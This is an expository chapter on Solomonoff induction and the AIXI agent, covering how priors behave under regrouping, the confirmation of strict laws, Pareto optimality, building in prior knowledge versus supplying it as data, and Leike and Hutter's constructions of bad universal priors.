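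The effect on "all ravens are black" is much larger. Suppose there are a million ravens and both observers have seen the same 1,000, all black. The first observer gives the hypothesis a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about one in a thousand. The second gives it about one in a million. With ten non-black categories instead of two, the probability would be about 10^−30. The evidence is the same in each case, so the extra categories alone account for the difference.

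Jeffreys' prior fails this test too. Many standard priors amount to pretending that one has already seen each category α times. The predicted probability of a category is then

(its count + α) / (total count + α × number of categories)

The uniform prior gives each category α = 1 imaginary sightings, and Jeffreys' prior gives each α = 1/2. Merging white and colored into "non-black" gives the merged category 2α imaginary sightings, while an observer who never split it would have given it α. The two agree only if α = 0, and then a single black raven makes the observer certain that the next one will be black. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* mentions a solution by the statistician Peter Walley, who uses a set of priors instead of a single one.

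### Why the universal weights survive both changes

Hutter argues that weights of 2^(−K(θ)) pass both tests, up to a constant factor. Rescaling is the easy case because, like a change of data format, it is a conversion f that changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most about 2^K(f).

For regrouping, let f turn each fine-grained hypothesis θ′ into a coarse one θ. It might take three shares for black, white and colored ravens and return the black share alone. Many different θ′ lead to the same θ, so the coarse hypothesis inherits the sum of their weights:

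Σ 2^(−K(θ′)), over all θ′ with f(θ′) = θ

Hutter showed that this sum equals 2^(−K(θ)) up to a constant factor. The sum cannot be much smaller, because a short program can take θ and search for a θ′ that f maps to θ. That θ′ is hardly more complex than θ, so its weight alone is at least a constant fraction of 2^(−K(θ)).

The sum also cannot exceed 2^(−K(θ)) by more than a constant factor. The sums for all θ add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate each of them from below. Larger weights correspond to shorter codes, and K(θ) exceeds the code length that any such set of weights would give θ by at most a constant.

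Suppose a coarse hypothesis is split into 1,024 finer ones, each of which takes ten more bits to specify than the original. Under the universal prior, each finer hypothesis gets 1/1,024 of the original weight, so their total weight is unchanged. Indifference gives each of them a full share, so the split increases their combined share.

The weak point is that the constant factor can be large. If the conversion and the search together take 20 bits, the two sets of weights can differ by a factor of about a million. Jeffreys' rule gives exactly the same prior after any smooth rescaling, so it handles rescaling better than the universal prior does. The universal prior has the advantage that its guarantee also covers regrouping and that it applies to hypotheses of every kind.

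### What this implies for the encoding of observations

The two raven observers differ only in their alphabets, which have two and three symbols, so the regrouping problem concerns the input space. Indifference performs worse as that space grows. The camera described earlier points at a dark wall and returns the same picture of 65,536 bits four billion times. An agent that starts with one imaginary sighting of every possible picture has 2^65536 imaginary sightings, which far outnumber the four billion real ones. It therefore still gives the familiar picture a probability of only about 2^−65504 in the next turn.

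Hutter considers a similar case for the universal prior, with an endlessly repeated picture whose complexity is a million bits. The general prediction bound allows on the order of a million errors, which is useless here. But a second bound covers the errors still to come after n observations and is proportional to

K(μ | observations so far) + K(n)

Once the agent has seen the first picture, the only thing left to describe about the environment is the instruction to repeat it, so K(μ | first picture) is a small constant and the agent will make only a few more errors. An agent with a wide interface needs a prior with this property, so the claim that any large enough interface is sufficient depends on the claim about the prior.

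The same invariance makes an old puzzle harder. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green up to some date and blue afterwards. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, sets the date at 2020 and lists the puzzle among the problems that deserve more work. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but in a language with a word for grue and none for green, the second is shorter. Swapping green and blue after the date is a short, reversible recoding of the observations, so the universal weights of the two hypotheses can differ only by a constant factor. Data from before that date fit both hypotheses, so the agent's preference for green depends entirely on the constant, which depends on the machine.

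### The zero-prior problem

Any density over θ also has a problem with strict laws. "All ravens are black" corresponds to the single point θ = 1, which has probability zero under a density. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so the probability stays at zero whatever the agent sees.

This is easy to miss with the uniform density, because its predictions for single cases look sensible. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the density to derive the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), which he applied to the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 days, and got a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would not rise the next day. He added that this holds only for someone who knows nothing else about the sun. But under the same density, the probability that the next k ravens are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls to zero as k grows,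 however large n is.

The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed limiting the number of ravens, but this does not help much. The *Treatise*'s response uses the figure above. After 1,000 black ravens out of a million, the law has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so an observer would be almost certain that some ravens are not black.

One could also give up strict laws and settle for "at least 99 per cent of ravens are black". Under the uniform density, this weaker claim has a probability of 99.996 per cent after 1,000 black ravens. Hutter calls this "not unreasonable" but unattractive. The *Treatise* objects that this would mean banning sentences with "all" from the language or leaving them meaningless. This objection is less convincing than the mathematics around it, since an agent that only needs to predict the next thousand ravens may never need the strict law.

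The alternative is to give θ = 1 a nonzero probability. The table compares four starting beliefs about an unlimited population after 100 black ravens in a row.

| Starting belief | Next raven is not black | Next 1,000 ravens are all black | All ravens are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over black and non-black | 0.98% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Uniform over black, white and colored | 1.9% | 0.85% | 0 |
| Jeffreys' prior over black and non-black | 0.50% | 30% | 0 |
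| Half on "all are black", the rest uniform | 0.01% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

The lump works, but it is tailored to one law. A fair coin needs another lump at 1/2, a fair die needs one at 1/6, and someone may have a good reason to propose one at 1/π. No prior can give a positive weight to every real number, because there are too many of them for the weights to have a finite sum. The computable numbers are few enough, and they include every value for which anyone could write down a rule. The universal prior puts a lump on each of them, with larger lumps on simpler numbers.

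Under the universal prior, belief in "all ravens are black" approaches certainty if the observations come from any computable process that never produces an exception. The ravens need not be a random sample, which matters because ornithologists do not pick them at random. The *Treatise* leaves open how fast the belief grows.

The speed matters for the philosopher Carl Gustav Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white sock, like a black raven, should support the law. The natural answer is that the sock's support is negligible and the raven's is much greater. The *Treatise* suggests, without proof, that Solomonoff's theory gives the same result.

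After n black ravens, M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to the next one not being black. This probability jumps whenever n has a short description. If 2^20 takes 15 fewer bits to describe than typical numbers near it, an exception is about 33,000 times likelier there under M. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but answers that unusual things do sometimes happen at simple numbers, as when people expected software to fail at the start of the year 2000. He also points out that these probabilities have a finite sum, and that the jumps become less sharp when the agent does not know exactly where the count began.

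### Pareto optimality

Hutter's evidence that AIXI is the best unbiased agent includes its Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If such a policy existed, the weighted sum of its values across environments would exceed AIXI's, because every environment has a positive weight. That is impossible, since AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest weighted sum.

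AIXI's Pareto optimality means that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. It does not rule out an agent that does far better in thousands of environments and slightly worse in one. It also does not single out the universal prior, since the proof requires only positive weights. An agent with any other positive weights over the same environments is Pareto optimal too, including one that gives nearly all its belief to a single complicated environment.

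Hutter noticed the first gap and proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which rules out gaining a lot in many environments by losing a little in a few. However, the property weights gains and losses by the prior itself, so anyone who doubts those weights has no reason to accept the balance. Suppose the prior gives a simple environment a weight of 0.999 and a complex one 0.001. AIXI earns 10 in the first and nothing in the second, while a rival earns 9 and 900. AIXI has the higher weighted total, 9.99 to about 9.89, but with equal weights the rival would win by a wide margin.

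Another result, by Hutter, gives more assurance on narrower classes of environments. If some single policy eventually earns close to the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then so does an agent that mixes the environments of that class. Such classes include slot machines with unknown odds, repeated games and prediction tasks. The class of all computable environments does not qualify, because it contains the traps in which one wrong opening action loses every later reward.

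Hutter also mentions the easier defense of calling AIXI optimal by construction. Statisticians already say this of the agent that starts from a uniform prior and maximizes expected reward on slot machines. On this reading, theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows μ measure only how much harder the task is without that knowledge. But the agent's optimality is then only as convincing as its prior. In 2009 Hutter wrote that a convincing notion of optimality was still lacking, and that unlike in prediction, "victory cannot be claimed yet".

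### How large the constants are on short data

The case for calling the universal prior the least biased is stronger for prediction. Let w′ be any rival prior that a program of c bits can compute. The universal prior gives every environment at least 2^(−c) times the weight that w′ gives it, up to the usual constant. In every environment, a predictor that uses the universal prior has a total loss over all time that is at most about 0.69c higher than that of a predictor that uses w′. If w′ takes 50 bits to specify, this bound is about 35.

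No predictor could offer a much better guarantee that holds for all sequences. For example, sequences that begin with k random bits and continue with zeros typically have a complexity of about k, and any predictor gets half of the random bits wrong on average. The universal predictor makes at most about k errors on them, so another predictor could improve on its guarantee by at most a factor of two.

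The guarantee even covers environments that no program can describe exactly, such as a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number. The universal prior gives these environments zero weight. But a short program can compute Laplace's predictor, which learns any coin's bias from the frequency of heads, and M's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant. Excluding uncomputable environments therefore does little harm to M's predictions wherever some computable predictor does well.

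All these guarantees contain constants, and when there is little data, the constants determine which guarantee is better. For a fair coin, the total extra loss of Laplace's predictor grows with the logarithm of the number of flips, while M's never exceeds 0.69 K(μ). After a million flips, Laplace's predictor has an extra loss of only about 6.7, and M's limit is lower than that only if the complete program for the coin is shorter than ten bits. If the program takes 100 bits, M's limit falls below Laplace's extra loss after about 10^60 flips.

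Confirming a law can take even longer. Suppose an agent gives "all ravens are black" a starting weight of 2^(−c) and spreads the rest uniformly over θ, the chance that any given raven is black. It needs to see about 2^c black ravens before it considers the law as likely as not, which is about 1,000 ravens for c = 10, a million for c = 20 and 10^30 for c = 100. When c is large, its predictions become good long before then, because after 1,000 black ravens it expects the next to be black with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, however large c is.

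In 2006, Hutter considered a constant of 100 reasonable, perhaps even 2^30, and ruled out only something like 2^500. But even a constant of 100 bits could outweigh any evidence an agent collects early in its life.

Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary, but replies that no real forecaster starts from a short sequence. If x is the few observations at hand and y is a record of everything science has found so far, the agent should predict the continuation of the long string yx, where the choice between reasonable machines matters much less. Alternatively, the agent can measure complexity relative to y, replacing K(ν) with K(ν | y). Since K(ν | y) exceeds K(ν) by at most a constant, extra knowledge can weaken the prediction bound by at most that constant.

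The reply works when the hypotheses differ in how well they predict the record y. Each observation shifts the relative weight toward the hypothesis that predicted it better, and a long record can far outweigh a constant of 100 bits. But if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything in y and differ only about what comes next, as green and grue did before 2020, their relative weight stays what it was at the start, however long the record is.

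## Whether prior knowledge should be built in or supplied as data

The universal prior suits a designer who knows nothing about the agent's environment, but designers usually know a lot about it. Someone who builds a household robot knows that floors are solid, that batteries run down and which language the owners speak. Hutter considers three ways to handle this knowledge. A designer can write it into the agent's starting beliefs, show it to the agent as data, or look for facts general enough to suit every agent.

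In his 2003 paper, Hutter writes that the agent doesn't need extra knowledge built in, because it can receive that knowledge in its first few turns. The same paper contains three arguments for building knowledge in, which concern robots that can die, the amount of computation required, and what evolution may have stored in our genes.

### Changing the starting beliefs

In the strict form of the first treatment, the designer removes from the mixture ξ every environment that contradicts the known facts. In the soft form, the designer keeps all environments but gives more weight to those that fit the facts. The bound on the summed squared differences is ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true environment, so a larger w gives a lower bound. For the 4,000-bit environment of tic-tac-toe through a clean camera, w is 2^(−4000) and the bound is 2,773. Multiplying w by 2^1000 lowers the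 bound by 693.

According to Hutter, prior knowledge is difficult to build in because people often have only an informal description of what they know. Suppose the designer knows that cups usually break when they fall on stone. The mixture consists of programs that print images of 65,536 bits, and nothing in them is labeled "cup" or "stone". To apply the fact, the designer needs a test that picks out the programs whose images show falling cups, and writing that test requires solving much of computer vision. Even a precise fact can be impossible to check, because there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever print a picture of an illegal move in a game, just as there is none for determining whether it will ever halt.

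The strict form also leaves no way to recover if the designer mistakenly removes the true environment, because its weight is then zero and no evidence can raise it. Under the soft form, mistakenly dividing that weight by a million adds only about 14 to the bound. *From AGI to ASI* raises a related worry that restricting the agent to environments like our own would bring in strong assumptions, at least implicitly. It mentions changing the reference machine as a softer option.

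### Everything known as the first observation

Hutter's universal treatment avoids the translation. The designer puts all available knowledge into one long string z, in almost any format, and the agent receives z before any other input. Hutter's example is a dump of Wikipedia.

The gain follows from counting bits. Suppose the agent receives z and then meets the environment μ. One hypothesis in its mixture covers this whole course of events by first describing z, in K(z) bits, and then using z to describe μ, in another K(μ | z) bits. Its starting weight is about 2^(−K(z) − K(μ | z)). When z has arrived, every hypothesis that predicted something else drops out, and the weight that remains is about 2^(−K(z)) in total. The share of the correct hypothesis is therefore about 2^(−K(μ | z)), and the bound on the squared differences still to come falls

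from K(μ) · ln 2 to about K(μ | z) · ln 2

The exact bound adds K(n) · ln 2, as with the endlessly repeated picture, where n here is the number of turns that z takes up.

Tic-tac-toe in a real room, with shadows and a tilted table, came to about 101,000 bits, so the bound allowed some 7 million turns in which a probability is off by more than 0.1. Suppose z is a gigabyte of text, pictures and software that covers the rules of the game and how lamps and hands look on camera, and that 2,000 bits are enough to describe this particular table, lamp and opponent. K(n) adds about 25 bits to that description. At 65,536 bits per turn and one turn per second, supplying z takes 122,000 turns, or 34 hours. The bound then allows about 140,000 bad turns, which last 39 hours instead of 81 days.

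The agent makes many errors when predicting z itself. If the gigabyte compresses to a tenth of its size, z has a complexity of 800 million bits, far more than the game's. These errors do no harm as long as no reward depends on them.

False statements in z also do limited harm. The agent learns only that a text contains a sentence, not that the sentence is true, and later percepts can show how well the text matches the world. Hutter expects the agent to "understand" the data after a few turns if the algorithm for interpreting them is short.

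*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) calls putting z in front of the observations "a kind of grand transfer learning scheme", where transfer learning means using what was learned on one task for another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends this when the prior knowledge consists of past observations, but prefers measuring complexity relative to z when the knowledge is a strongly believed partial theory. Measuring complexity this way is the soft reweighting of the first treatment, except that nobody has to formalize the facts by hand.

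The smaller bound holds for predictions but is less certain for an agent's rewards. In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter notes that after a given history, the weight of an environment ν is in general not close to 2^(−K(ν | history)). If it were, his weak bounds for acting agents would shrink to practical ones, so he calls it highly important to rescue the property in some form. The lack of this property also weakens the earlier argument that a limit of 2^K(μ) failures falls to about 2^K(μ | history). The same list includes the question of how to incorporate prior knowledge.

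### Why a shared history makes short data less ambiguous

People shown the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 agree that the next number is 1. In Solomonoff's theory, the six symbols alone do not determine that answer, because predictions from such short data depend on the reference machine. Hutter explains the agreement by the long history, z, that people bring to the puzzle. On his account, their prediction is non-arbitrary exactly when all reasonable machines make essentially the same prediction given z followed by the six symbols.

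A long z can make different machines' predictions more similar by providing evidence. Suppose one machine gives the rule "runs stop after six symbols" a 100-bit advantage over the rule "runs go on". If z contains 1,000 longer runs, and the first rule gave each of them only an even chance of continuing past the sixth symbol, that rule loses about 1,000 bits, which more than cancels its advantage.

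Supplied data can also help by containing interpreters for other programming languages. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, observe that when an interpreter is stored in the available data, a program can give its address instead of spelling it out. An address in a gigabyte takes 33 bits, and marking where the interpreter ends might bring the total to 50. For an interpreter of 20,000 bits, the largest possible difference between the starting weights two machines assign to a hypothesis then drops from a factor of about 10^6020 to about 10^15.

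That is a huge improvement, but 10^15 is still large enough to decide a prediction when z is irrelevant to it, as with green and grue before 2020. Joining separate data sets into one string also adds information, an objection that belongs to the debate about the choice of machine. Hutter's claim is plausible for number puzzles and everyday predictions, where the shared record contains many similar cases, but much less plausible for questions that have no precedent.

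### Short programs with access to the web

Ebtekar and colleagues define the prior in terms of the data supplied. Their reference machine has a second tape, q, which holds everything the observer can consult, such as a snapshot of the web. The prior, written M^q, favors programs that are short for a machine that can read q. They call this machine with its tape an "information vantage point". For example, the text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but a computer with internet access can specify it with a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

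Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor, with code p, on any data x. Up to a constant, M^q's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the information about x that p contains and q lacks. For example, a rival that contains 500 bits of advance knowledge about tomorrow's football results can beat M^q by about 500 bits. Including a million random digits in a rival's code gives it no advantage, although a bound based on code length would have allowed an advantage of millions of bits.

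They also prove that no short program can create such information, even if it uses random numbers. An engineer can supply everything she knows, but she cannot create more. The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative will do much better. It does not guarantee accuracy or take computing time into account.

### Facts true of nearly every environment

Hutter's third treatment concerns generic knowledge, meaning facts that hold in nearly every environment an agent could meet. His examples are locality (things directly affect only what is near them), continuity (things change gradually) and lasting objects that have properties and that an agent can move. Hutter sees four problems with building in such facts, although doing so seems harmless because they favor no particular task.

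One objection to building in prior knowledge is that no such knowledge is certain. The world may change completely tomorrow, so an agent can permanently exclude only those environments that contradict its raw observations. This is a reason not to build in prior knowledge by excluding environments outright, but a designer could still give less weight to some, such as those without lasting objects.

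Another problem is that the facts describe the universe, while μ describes only the small part of it that the agent meets, and specifying where the agent is in the universe may itself take many bits. A third problem is that seeing the world from this position can distort locality, continuity and objects. In a photograph, the rim of a cup may touch a hill that is ten kilometers away. A ball that rolls behind a box disappears from the input and comes back later. For an agent whose whole interface is a web browser, one click can replace a page about Lima with a page about algebra. The rule that neighboring inputs change together therefore mostly fails for a browser, though it roughly holds for a camera.

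The last problem is that generic facts amount to a constant number of bits. Suppose a 5,000-bit program can express locality, continuity and lasting objects, and all of it is useful for the game in the real room.

| What the agent starts with | Bits left to learn | Bound on the summed squared differences | Turns that may be off by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101,000 | 70,000 | 7.0 million (81 days) |
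| Generic facts | 96,000 | 66,500 | 6.7 million (77 days) |
| The gigabyte z | 2,025 | 1,400 | 140,000 (39 hours) |

Generic facts save four days, and they would save no more in an environment of a billion bits. Hutter concludes that such facts do not help much in theory but might in practice. Computing time is one reason for the difference. In an exhaustive search through programs, each bit the agent already has halves the number of candidates, so 5,000 bits cut the search by a factor of about 10^1505.

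*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) derives a related limit on what an agent can learn from past tasks. If some process q generates both past and future tasks, past tasks can inform the agent about future ones only by revealing q, so they provide at most K(q) bits. When q is simple, the agent never gets more than a constant speed-up, however much data it sees. In the extreme case, tasks are drawn from the universal prior itself, which has a short description, so experience teaches the agent nothing that helps with later tasks. An encyclopedia is valuable to an agent because the real world contains many particular facts that no short program would produce.

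The history of computer vision fits Hutter's verdict. Convolutional networks build in locality and the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Ebtekar and colleagues recount that these networks greatly outperformed older programs that relied on hand-designed image features, and that methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks. The computer scientist Richard Sutton generalized from such cases in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that building in how we think we think does not work in the long run. A fixed stock of generic facts should matter less as data and computing power grow. But Sutton's examples come from systems that could make millions of mistakes in training without serious consequences.

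### A robot that can die before it learns

Some agents cannot recover from those mistakes. Hutter considers a robot that earns reward for doing its job. Worn parts lower its performance and therefore its reward, so it has a reason to maintain itself. But it may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with a reward of zero in every later turn. It could not have learned of this danger from its earlier rewards, and it cannot use the lesson once it has stopped.

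The prediction bound helps little. If the battery lasts eight hours, the robot has 28,800 turns at one per second. For the real room, the bound allows poor predictions on 7 million turns, more than 240 times as many. Even with the gigabyte z, it allows them on almost five times as many turns as the battery provides. These are upper limits, so the robot may learn much faster, but nothing guarantees that it will find the charger in time.

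Hutter concludes that such a robot "cannot start from scratch". It needs some rudimentary built-in abilities, though he adds that they may not be so rudimentary. Animals survive through reflexes, innate behavior, internal rewards tied to the state of their organs, and protection while they are young. Simpler species depend more on reflexes, while humans have years of safe childhood. He thinks robot builders can choose from the same range. In his slides, Hutter proposes training a robot in a safe place before leaving it alone on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He also gives a Mars robot a reward that depends partly on its battery level, so a falling charge lowers the reward long before the robot stops.

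A safe childhood supplies knowledge as data, so the example shows only that survival skills must arrive before the first fatal mistake, not that they must be in the program. A manual could be enough for AIXI if the early data also showed that what manuals say about batteries tends to come true. The slides leave open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs some of it from the start.

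### What evolution may have stored

Hutter recommends special-purpose algorithms for vision, language and movement because even an immortal robot has limited computing power. The same code can also be supplied as data. In the earlier example, a policy that played from pictures needed 3,000 extra bits to read them, which multiplied AIXItl's computing time by 2^3000. If the image-reading code is already in z, the policy can call it with an address of about 50 bits, and the factor falls to 2^50, or about 10^15, provided that the policy can still meet AIXItl's proof requirement. However, someone or some process, such as evolution, must first have found the code.

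Hutter calls the evolutionary gathering of information a serious problem for his approach. His example is Ω, the "number of wisdom" studied by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is the probability that a program made of coin flips eventually halts. The first n binary digits of Ω would settle whether each program of up to n bits halts, so 100 digits would answer about 10^30 questions that no general method can answer. The time needed to compute n digits grows faster than any computable function of n. Hutter suggests that, over billions of years, evolution could have coded something like Ω into our genes, where it now guides human reasoning. A simple learning algorithm might then be far too slow to acquire the same information.

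His remedy is to copy the information from our genes or brains into the machine. The slides call this the "cheating solution". The paper admits that the important part would still be missing, because nobody could derive an efficient intelligence from a simple definition.

The comparison with Ω is probably too strong. Hutter himself believes that the part of physics relevant to humans is mainly computable. If so, evolution is a long computation, and it can have found only what a computer of similar power could find in a similar time. The argument is then only about how much computation is needed. Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Some of what we know today, such as the output of modern telescopes or chance turns in art and politics, was not available in 1960, and no amount of thinking would have produced it. Other knowledge, possibly including the design of today's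 neural networks, was within reach of anyone with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato. AIXI needs only the first kind as data, but a real agent benefits from both because its computation is limited.

They also use an example from evolution to show that not everything can come from data. Each creature in a population is born with a fixed rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns it unchanged survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all possible rules in equal shares, the survivors' rules still give every possible answer to a new number in equal shares. If the fourth day brings a new number, only one in nineteen of them survives, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

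The same holds for a learner that starts with no preference among rules and then reads all of Wikipedia. It also holds for one that tries to learn from past problems which preferences work, since that is itself a learning problem. Real evolution started with a bias toward simplicity, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that some bias has to come before all data, and they choose a bias toward programs that are short given what is already available.

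### Where implementation ends and training begins

Apart from that first bias, there is hardly any difference in the theory between building knowledge in and supplying it as data. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) expresses this in one equation. If a reference machine has extensive knowledge of some field built in, that knowledge can always be moved to a memory bank that a plain machine consults, and the probabilities stay the same. The paper adds that for large-scale problems the memory bank cannot be empty, because a solution would then be infeasible. Hutter similarly concedes that although a designer could present special-purpose algorithms in the first percept, it would be "cheating" to say afterwards that the agent contained none. He calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp".

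The choice of channel still affects how fast knowledge can be supplied. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and only when both values are equally likely, which is why Hutter advises teachers to reward about the better half of an agent's actions. If only one action in a hundred earns a reward, each turn conveys about 0.08 bits on average. Teaching 100,000 bits through rewards takes at least 28 hours at one turn per second, compared with two turns through a camera-sized input.

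Current practice makes the boundary still harder to draw. A company trains a neural network on much of the web and then deploys it as an agent, sometimes with a pretrained model of likely actions. The text was data during training but is built-in knowledge for the deployed agent. *From AGI to ASI* favors supplying prior knowledge as data. It grants that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice and suggests a possible remedy, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximately universal predictor on it.

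*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues that new agents should not have to repeat all the exploration of their predecessors or inherit their limitations. It proposes a lasting store of explicit knowledge that later agents can test and revise, alongside shared neural networks trained to use it. It also argues that a network's parameters should not be the only authoritative copy of this knowledge, and that models other than the one that wrote the records should be able to read them. AIXI would not need this last requirement, since it can decode nearly any format with a few more bits, but an agent with limited computation may get nothing from an archive in a format it cannot read.

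## The view that choosing the machine is choosing a bias

The bounds in the earlier sections leave out a constant that depends on the reference machine. This constant matters little when predicting a long sequence, since a badly chosen machine adds only a fixed amount to the total loss. An agent has no such guarantee, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Pressing A gives a reward of 0.3, and pressing B gives 1. The agent starts out a million times more confident in a false hypothesis than in the true one. Under the false hypothesis, A also gives 0.3, but pressing B ends all reward forever. A predictor could overcome that head start in 20 turns if the false hypothesis gave each percept half the probability that the true one gives it. But the two hypotheses make the same predictions about pressing A, so if the agent presses only A, the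 odds are still a million to one after a billion turns. At those odds, the agent expects far less reward from pressing B than from pressing A.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a universal prior can have this defect, so no counterpart of the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. They grant that while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value.

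### Mixing a belief into a universal prior

The constructions build on a short lemma. Let ξ be a universal prior and ρ any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal prior, for any positive fractions q and q′ that add up to at most 1. A prior counts as universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. Multiplying all the weights by q keeps them positive, and ρ gets an extra q′ on top.

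With q = q′ = 1/2, a machine can produce ξ′ by first reading one bit of its program. If the bit is 0, it simulates ρ, and if the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the program to the old machine U.

The change has little effect on a predictor. Since ξ′ gives every string at least q times the probability that ξ gives it, the total loss rises by at most ln(1/q), which is 6.9 even when ρ has 99.9 per cent of the weight. The effect on an agent depends on what ρ implies about untried actions.

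### The indifference prior

For an agent with a lifetime of m turns and two possible actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter define a machine U′ that treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. U′ runs the rest of the program on U, but in each turn where the mask has a 1, it flips the agent's action before the program receives it. If the mask is 101 and the agent chooses 1, 1, 0, the environment receives 0, 1, 1.

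Under the universal prior, the machine's input bits are random, so all masks are equally likely. Whatever the agent does, the environment receives every possible sequence of actions with the same probability. The percepts therefore don't depend on the actions, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI's tie-breaking rule determines its behavior.

Experience doesn't help the agent predict the next mask bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 even if pressing 1 has paid off in each of the last ten turns. The hypothesis that actions always reach the environment unchanged corresponds to a mask of m zeros, which starts with 2^(−m) of the prior weight given to the masks. Each turn reveals at most one bit of the mask, so the agent can't learn the whole mask before its lifetime ends.

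This machine is contrived. All its programs are at least as long as the agent's lifetime, and for the 2^32 turns Hutter has in mind, the mask alone would take up half a gigabyte. The theorem also fails if the designer fixes the machine and then lengthens the agent's life. Leike and Hutter note that prediction has a similar weakness, since a bound of about K(x) errors guarantees nothing about the first m symbols of x if K(x) is larger than m.

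### The dogmatic prior

The next construction needs no long programs. Choose any computable policy π, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure, ν returns a reward of 0 in every turn. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". They then form the prior

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. The odds of ν against ξ are 1 to ε. They stay there while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees.

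In the two-button example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and π is the policy of always pressing A. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of 99 per cent. Suppose it has pressed A long enough for ξ to predict an average reward of 0.3.

| | Average reward under ν (99%) | Average reward under ξ (1%) | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Press B | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

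So the agent presses A, and the table stays the same in every later turn. A single press of B followed by a positive reward would refute ν, but the agent considers the test too dangerous. It would try B only if the average reward it expected from A fell to about 0.01 or less.

If the lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a prior of this kind under which that policy is the only optimal one. If the lifetime is infinite but the agent discounts later rewards, then for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior brings AIXI's expected reward within that margin of the policy's in every environment.

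The policy can be foolish. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. A dogmatic AIXI averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter stress that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI. One exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead and considers only a suitable class of environments in which it can always return to where it was.

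The dogmatic agent's reasoning is sound. The robot whose battery can run out for good should avoid some untested behavior for the same reason, though in its case the danger is real. Neither agent can find out whether the danger is real without taking the risk.

### The Gödel prior

AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limited computation, inherits both problems and adds a third. It runs only programs with a proof, in some formal system, that they never overrate their expected reward, and it follows the one with the highest rating.

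Let the formal system be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let q be a program that lists everything provable from those axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove that q never halts.

A slightly different reference machine first runs q for k steps in turn k. If q has halted, the machine prints a rating of 2, which is above the highest possible value of 1. Otherwise it works like the original.

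Since q never halts, the new machine prints exactly what the old one does. However, a proof that some program never overrates itself on the new machine would also prove that q never halts, and no such proof exists. AIXItl therefore has no approved programs to run, whatever limits the designer sets on program length, running time and proof length.

This "Gödel prior" exploits AIXItl's reliance on proofs without distorting the agent's beliefs, since the two machines give every hypothesis the same weight. A program that approximates AIXI's choices directly, and keeps improving its guesses as long as time allows, would avoid the problem.

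### The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average performance over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over environments ν

If values are scaled to between 0 and 1, the score also lies in that range. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided it uses the same machine as the measure. An equally capable agent that minimizes reward gets the lowest. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give a reward of 1 on every turn and others give 0, whatever the agent does.

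The dogmatic prior makes these scores depend on the machine. A table can list the reward minimizer's first k actions for every possible history. The table is finite, so a policy that follows it is computable. If k is large enough, discounting makes the remaining turns almost irrelevant, so this policy scores close to the minimum. Some universal prior makes AIXI imitate it, so Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure built on another.

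Keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure is even easier. The measure can give 99.9 per cent of its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while a policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Similarly, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some machine.

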